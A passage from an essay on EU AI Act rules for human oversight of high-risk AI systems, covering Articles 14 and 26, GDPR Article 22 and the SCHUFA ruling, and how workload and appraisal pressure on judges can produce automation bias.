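These rules would only indirectly affect a judge with 744 cases and a deviation score, because Article 14 is mainly about how the provider, the company that builds the system, designs it. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that workload, training and the working environment also cause automation bias, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls these. Even if a provider supplies a working override button and a warning about automation bias, a court can still give its judges no time to use the button.

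The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, and "authority" could include the power to override without a superior's approval. But the article sets no minimum time per case and doesn't mention targets, appraisals or bonuses. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, and a court president could cite that freedom to defend a heavy caseload.

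Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together as requiring deployers to also act on the causes of automation bias they control. On that reading, giving reviewers an impossible workload could breach the Act. This would be difficult to prove, since a single bad decision rarely shows that someone relied too much on a machine. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps on many decisions. Deployers must keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and logs showing 200 approvals at 30 seconds each would be hard to explain. But these logs wouldn't show the false rejection rate or a judge's first view unless someone had designed the system to record them.

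Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers may design systems that encourage reviewers to reject too many AI outputs, because automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names. The Act doesn't require anyone to report how often reviewers wrongly accept or wrongly reject outputs.

Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system of this type helps make a decision about them, which is more than defendants in Shanghai usually get. But it doesn't entitle people to see the recommendation before the decision.

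European law has gone further in asking whether human review is real. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a person had the power to decide otherwise, and even if the provider and deployer met their oversight duties under the AI Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a similar position in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, under which adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

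Most Chinese judges would pass that last test, because they can overturn a recommendation. The harder cases are those in which a judge has that power but also has a queue of files and a superior who will ask why the recommendation was overturned. To address these cases, an EU regulator would have to ask deployers for information that neither article lists, such as the number of cases per reviewer, the time spent on each, and whether an override can lower anyone's score.
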